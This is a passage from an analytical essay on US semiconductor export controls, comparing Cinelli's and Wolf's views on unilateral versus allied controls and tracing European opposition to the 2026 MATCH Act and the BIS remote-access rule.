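She had also compared 19 government lists of Chinese companies and often found the same name on ten or eleven of them. Harrell agreed that they overlapped but said the differences were partly deliberate. Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, is on lists that restrict its access to American technology and investment. If the Treasury put Huawei on its strictest sanctions list, European phone networks might struggle to keep their existing Huawei equipment running. A merged list would therefore still have to show which restrictions apply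 to each company, so it would save exporters some searching, but they would still need to do the legal analysis.

Cinelli complained that agencies often explain licence decisions only by citing "national security" or "foreign policy", which doesn't help a company avoid repeating a mistake. Wolf wanted the standards to be public but individual applications to stay confidential, so that companies would be candid. Cinelli replied that the Treasury had released hundreds of pages of its own licences after a request from the *New York Times*, apparently without similar concerns.

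The AUKUS approach probably wouldn't work with the Netherlands or Japan. Britain and Australia already shared intelligence with the United States through Five Eyes, and Cinelli said the more detailed information they received through AUKUS had helped counterbalance economic arguments. Congress also required them to have export controls comparable to America's to get easier licensing, and Australia changed its law to qualify. The Netherlands and Japan are not in Five Eyes, and the Dutch have to work within EU law. CSIS (2025) concluded that American strategy now depends on whether allies can impose controls outside the existing regimes.

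Cinelli told the Commission that differences between legal systems would affect allies' ability to agree, and that American "powers of persuasion right now are not so great". When a commissioner proposed a true blacklist of Chinese companies, she asked whether Washington was willing to take on "the ire of our partners and allies". That question is the closest she came to saying that acting alone harms alliances, but she was discussing financial sanctions, not the chip rules.

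AUKUS also has a different purpose, because it makes trade easier among its members, whereas Washington wanted the Dutch and Japanese to sell less to China. Easier access to American technology can still be an incentive, as it is in the licence exception of September 2024. That exception doesn't require countries to join an intelligence alliance, so it is probably a more realistic model for the Netherlands and Japan than AUKUS.

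The US government appears to have adopted little of Cinelli's domestic programme. The Commerce and State control lists are still separate. A 2025 law requires the Commerce Department to report to Congress on licence applications involving certain listed companies, but it doesn't entitle applicants to an explanation. In September 2025 BIS extended the Entity List's restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed parties, then suspended the change for a year that November. Cinelli had wanted the government to help exporters identify such companies, but under the rule exporters had to trace the owners themselves.

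## Small coalitions, allied doubts and the cost of acting alone

Most of Cinelli's recommendations concerned how the US government runs its own export control system. Kevin Wolf thought the harder task was working with other countries. He wanted plurilateral controls among the few countries that make a technology, and argued in *Testimony before the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission* (2024) that winning those countries over should be the government's highest export control priority.

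### Wolf's case for a coalition of producers

Like Pelter, Wolf expected foreign competitors to fill the orders that American companies have to refuse. He thought unilateral controls would also drive innovation abroad. If only the United States stops sales of an etching machine to China, the machine's Californian manufacturer has a reason to develop the next model in Japan, with foreign engineers and parts, so that American rules no longer apply to it. The foreign direct product rule slows this down, but over the years foreign manufacturers can design American technology out of their machines. Wolf therefore expected unilateral controls to work well while American companies dominate a field and to fail later, sooner for some technologies than for others. If Japan adopts the same control, Japanese companies can't take the order either, and the Californian company gains nothing by moving development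 there.

By the same reasoning, a control that officials impose only to help American companies will end up hurting those companies, because no ally will copy it.

Wassenaar couldn't produce the controls Wolf had in mind, partly because of Russia's veto and partly because its members set it up to deal with weapons and closely related goods. Most allied export laws have the same narrow scope. The American rules of October 2022 reached much further back along the supply chain. Washington had long controlled the radiation-hardened chip inside a missile, and it now added the supercomputer that helps design the missile, the chips in the supercomputer, the machines that make those chips and the engineers who keep the machines running. Wolf called this controlling "the thing to make the thing", and many allied officials had no legal power to do it. He wanted allied legislatures to give them that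 power. He also wanted a new regime alongside the four existing ones and an American special envoy who would travel full-time between allied capitals.

Wolf's evidence that a smaller group can move faster is the Australia Group, the only one of the four regimes with neither Russia nor China as a member. He said it was also the only one still making significant changes to its lists, such as adding peptide synthesisers and the novichok nerve agents. But its members already agreed that chemical weapons were a threat, and few of them had a large market to lose. A group that wanted to restrict chipmaking equipment would have neither advantage.

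Wolf offered 16 ideas for making the controls more attractive to allies, and admitted that most were "probably bad ideas" for other reasons. One was to guarantee participating countries access to critical minerals and to stockpile those China might withhold. This would address a weakness, since Wolf thought allies were much more exposed to Chinese retaliation than the United States was. Another was to remove American tariffs in the sector being controlled. For example, if the Dutch controlled exports of chipmaking equipment, the United States would drop its tariffs on Dutch chipmaking equipment. He also suggested requiring licences for exports to allies until they adopted the same controls, which is more pressure than reward. The licence exception that BIS introduced four months later, in September 2024, works in much the same way.

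None of these ideas would be enough if an ally saw no danger to itself. Wolf wanted allied armed forces to join the discussions, because in most countries only trade and foreign ministries handle export controls.

Wolf denied that his plan was an excuse for doing nothing, and accepted unilateral controls in several cases. He said the United States should restrict instruments of torture and mass surveillance on principle, even if other countries keep selling them. It can also act alone to protect its soldiers, or where it has a unique technological lead. For emerging and foundational technologies, ECRA allows unilateral controls but requires them to become multilateral within three years, unless there is a good reason to keep them unilateral. Wolf concluded that officials who act alone in an emergency should have good reason to expect allies to follow soon.

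That is fairly close to Cinelli's idea of a temporary control, except that ECRA's three-year limit pressures officials to find partners. Michael Wessel, a commissioner who co-chaired the 2024 hearing, was less patient than either. He did not want the country "to wait for laggards to come along", according to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Hearing on Key Economic Strategies for Leveling the U.S.-China Playing Field* (2024).

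### What allied audiences told Wolf

Wolf often spoke at export control conferences in allied countries, and most of the people he met there didn't accept the reasons for the new rules. He heard, "North Korea is a threat. China is a market." Someone asked what memory chips with 128 layers had to do with a nuclear weapon. Many saw no military purpose in the rules and assumed that Washington was favouring its own companies or collecting leverage for its wider dealings with Beijing. Some understood the policy but kept quiet, because it gave their own companies an advantage over American ones. Others thought that announcing the policy so openly had only made China develop the technology faster.

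These are one man's impressions of conferences, as he acknowledged, but the objections are reasonable. Nearly every step back along the supply chain, from the missile to the factory, extends the controls to more civilian customers, and the theory sets no limit. The exporter loses the sale at once, while the military benefit is distant and hard to measure. Wolf replied that China deliberately uses civilian technology to modernise its forces, and that allied pilots as well as American ones might have to face those forces. He also said that, as a lawyer for many American companies, he could confirm that the controls were not meant to help them. This is a good answer to the suspicion about motives, but it doesn't settle how far back the controls should go.

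The Dutch government takes a milder position than Wolf's audiences did. Answering questions from parliament in June, Sjoerdsma (2026) said the Netherlands broadly shared its partners' concerns about uncontrolled exports of advanced chip technology, but he objected to the method and called the Dutch approach "surgical". Under EU law, he said, Dutch policy does not single out any country and officials judge each application on its merits, so export control "is not an export ban".

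Members of parliament also asked about Chinese retaliation. Sjoerdsma declined to speculate, but he described a Chinese decree that allows countermeasures against foreign laws that have effects outside the countries that made them. Beijing has announced a list of foreign organisations and people who help carry out such laws. A Dutch company could therefore face American penalties for servicing a machine in China and Chinese penalties for refusing.

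### Whether the controls last

By the time of the 2024 hearing, Japan and the Netherlands had restricted certain machines. Wolf pointed out that no country had copied three other parts of the American system:

- controls on unlisted goods that would help a Chinese plant make advanced chips
- controls on goods for companies on the Entity List
- controls on services that a country's own citizens and companies provide to such plants

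An American engineer therefore needed a licence to help keep an advanced production line running at SMIC, but a Dutch or Japanese engineer did not need one from their own government. Wolf expected the shared controls on machines to delay China considerably. He thought the three unmatched controls had been disruptive but were "quickly becoming ineffective".

The gap in services was still open in 2026. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* reports that both countries let their companies service equipment in Chinese plants, including equipment the companies could no longer sell there. The gap matters because China has imported hundreds of Dutch immersion lithography machines, which need constant servicing, according to the *MATCH Act Primer* (2026), a briefing from the Vandenberg Coalition, a foreign policy group. The evidence on the other two controls is less direct. Tom's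 Hardware's *Congress moves to strip Commerce of chip export discretion* notes that neither country had adopted restrictions as broad as those Congress was considering. Dutch policy also does not single out any country, which leaves little room for a list of Chinese companies.

Wolf's description has therefore proved fairly accurate, but his forecast is harder to check. Confirming it would require evidence that Chinese plants had replaced the missing American parts and engineers with foreign ones and were producing as much as before. Wolf said he was reporting "anecdotes and impressions", and he regarded the conclusion as simple economics.

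The earlier controls on AI chips had a different kind of weakness. They required a licence to ship advanced chips to a company headquartered in China, wherever the chips were going, but the company could still rent computing power from someone else's data centre abroad. It didn't need a foreign competitor to Nvidia, and the data centre's owner didn't have to avoid American technology. This route would have stayed open even if every ally had copied the American controls on chip shipments.

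Cinelli gave no comparable forecast of how quickly unilateral controls lose their effect. Her 2021 proposal partly avoids the problem, because a stopgap only has to work until a permanent rule replaces it. Her 2024 criticism was mainly about how BIS had written and revised the chip controls.

### What American companies lose

Wolf believed that Americans were already losing jobs because of unilateral controls, but he had little data he could share, since companies keep such figures private. BIS didn't know either and lacked the staff to evaluate most of its own controls, so Wolf wanted Congress to fund a Commerce Department office solely for that work.

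In *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (Federal Reserve Bank of New York Staff Report 1096, 2024), Matteo Crosignani, Lina Han, Marco Macchiavelli and André Silva studied American suppliers whose Chinese customers had come under export controls. These suppliers became more likely to end relationships with Chinese customers, including customers the controls didn't target. The economists found no evidence that the suppliers moved this business home or to friendly countries. The suppliers' share prices fell by more than the market would explain, which wiped out $130 billion of their combined value. Their bank borrowing, profits and employment also fell.

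This is good evidence that export controls are expensive for American companies, but it doesn't show how much of the expense comes from acting alone. If Japan had imposed the same controls on the same day, an American supplier would still have lost its Chinese customer, but a Japanese competitor couldn't have taken the order and spent the profit on research. A fall in share prices also reflects the losses investors fear, which may be larger than the actual losses.

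The finding about untargeted customers supports Cinelli more than Wolf. She complained less about foreign competition than about the cost of complying, and she had said companies could hardly tell which Chinese partners were legitimate. A company in that position may drop all of them. Wolf's coalition would not solve this problem and might make it worse. He acknowledged that the controls allies had adopted one by one in 2024 didn't match exactly, which made compliance considerably more complex for companies that export from several countries.

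Dutch figures show what an ally has at stake. China accounted for 33 per cent of ASML's revenue in 2025, and the company expected about 20 per cent in 2026. A member of parliament cited these figures in a question to Sjoerdsma (2026), who didn't dispute them when he answered in May. They are little help in judging whether ASML loses sales to American firms, because its main competitors in lithography are Japanese. The expected fall may not be the result of controls, since Chinese chipmakers had bought so much equipment in advance.

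The American senators behind a bill on chipmaking equipment still see an unfair disadvantage. In Senate Democrats' *Leader Schumer and Senators Kim, Ricketts, Risch Introduce MATCH Act*, the Republican Pete Ricketts complains that American restrictions are stronger than those of close allies. Washington could remove the difference by relaxing its own rules, but the senators want it to get the allies to tighten theirs.

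### Pressure on allies in 2026

In her written statements, Cinelli does not discuss whether acting alone strains alliances, and she mentioned it only briefly at the 2024 hearing. By late 2026, more evidence on that question was available than she had at the time.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule on remote access to chips took effect on 19 November 2026. A foreign data centre that was already renting large amounts of computing power to a Chinese AI company has 90 days to get a licence to continue. The rule exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media. Data centres, chip exporters and foreign chip foundries have to investigate who owns their customers. Cinelli thought the government should make this kind of work easier.

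The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk of diversion. Companies with American headquarters or an American parent are exempt if they meet certain reporting requirements. An American cloud company in Malaysia can therefore receive chips on easier terms than a local competitor. BIS can argue that American companies are easier to supervise, but the exemption is unlikely to reassure those who already suspected Washington of pursuing industrial policy.

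BIS also warns that it will look for countries that "tolerate evasion" of the rule. It may restrict imports from them, require more licences for chips or give them a lower status in the American control system. Wolf, by contrast, suggested lower tariffs for countries that cooperate. Thailand is a treaty ally of the United States. The penalties were only threats when the rule took effect, so any damage they might do to relations is a prediction. The public had 60 days to comment, but only after the rule had taken effect, much as in 2022. BIS also replaced the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", as required by an executive order, adding to the confusion over definitions that Cinelli had complained about.

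The dispute with Europe is further along. In April 2026 members of both parties introduced the MATCH Act. According to *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026), an endorsement from the advocacy group FDD Action, the bill would give the Netherlands, Japan and other suppliers 150 days to match American restrictions on chipmaking equipment. If they didn't, BIS would have to extend American jurisdiction to all their chipmaking tools that contain American technology. Sjoerdsma told parliament that the drafts start from a presumption of denial for all of China and could require licences even to maintain machines customers already have.

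The bill has the same aim as Wolf's plan and would close the gap in services he described. But Wolf thought "diplomatic leverage and arm-twisting" alone would not get allies to adopt the necessary controls. The bill's supporters could reply that two more years of diplomacy had left the services gap open. In April John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on China, cited a report that ASML planned to begin shipping certain advanced lithography systems to China by the end of 2026, according to the committee's *Moolenaar Urges U.S. Engagement with the Netherlands to Close Export Control Loopholes* (2026).

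Dutch objections to American pressure predate this bill. Techzine's *Dutch government to question ASML export restrictions in Brussels* reports that several Dutch parties accused Washington of changing the rules unilaterally after it tightened an earlier restriction. Sjoerdsma has since objected to "cooperation by force", according to Bits&Chips' *Dutch minister pushes back on US bid to tighten China chip controls*.

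On 30 November Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden supported the Dutch in opposing the bill at a meeting of EU trade ministers, according to *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026), a summary of a Politico report published by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua. Several ministers raised the bill with the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, who had testified about tariffs at the same 2024 hearing as Cinelli and Wolf. Maroš Šefčovič, the EU's trade commissioner, said that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed". Two days later, beside the French president in Paris, the Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, called the proposed restrictions "extremely unwise", according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten calls US MATCH Act chip restrictions 'extremely unwise'* (2026).

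Šefčovič also insisted that European controls were effective and that there was "no leakage", according to Euronews' *EU pushes back against US bid to dictate China trade policy* (2026). Moolenaar's complaint is compatible with this, because European governments may be enforcing their rules well while those rules allow sales and repairs that Washington would forbid.

There is good evidence that the pressure has caused diplomatic strain, but less evidence that it has reduced cooperation. Šefčovič offered to deepen coordination "on an equal footing", and the Netherlands had joined Pax Silica in June while lobbying against the bill. The most serious warnings are about what the bill might do in the future. The Dutch lawmaker Nicole Maes called it "disastrous for ASML", and Zeiss, the German company that supplies ASML, said the measures could disrupt chip supply chains. Both companies have a commercial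 interest in the outcome, and Congress could still change the text.

As of 5 December Congress had not passed the MATCH Act, although support for chip controls in general was growing. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on 3 December the last senator whose approval was needed agreed to attach three export control bills to the annual defence bill. The main one would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class AI chips to China for at least 18 months. The Hague Insider's *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten takes fight over MATCH Act and ASML* (2026) reports that Jetten then announced a direct appeal to Congress over the MATCH Act. He evidently still thought it might pass.

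Allies also have to consider whether Washington will keep its own controls. Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) describes how Senate Democrats pressed President Trump over his dealings with Xi Jinping when the two met in September 2026. Their worry doesn't prove that he traded any controls away at that meeting, but he had done so before. In November 2025, BIS suspended its rule on companies owned by listed parties as part of a trade truce in which China suspended new controls on rare earths.

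That bargain gives some support to the people who had told Wolf that the controls were leverage. A Dutch minister who asks ASML to give up sales for security will find that request harder to explain if Washington later relaxes its own rule in exchange for minerals. The MATCH Act is the bill that has angered the Dutch most, but it might also make the American commitment more reliable because, according to ChinaTalk, no future president could reverse its controls alone.
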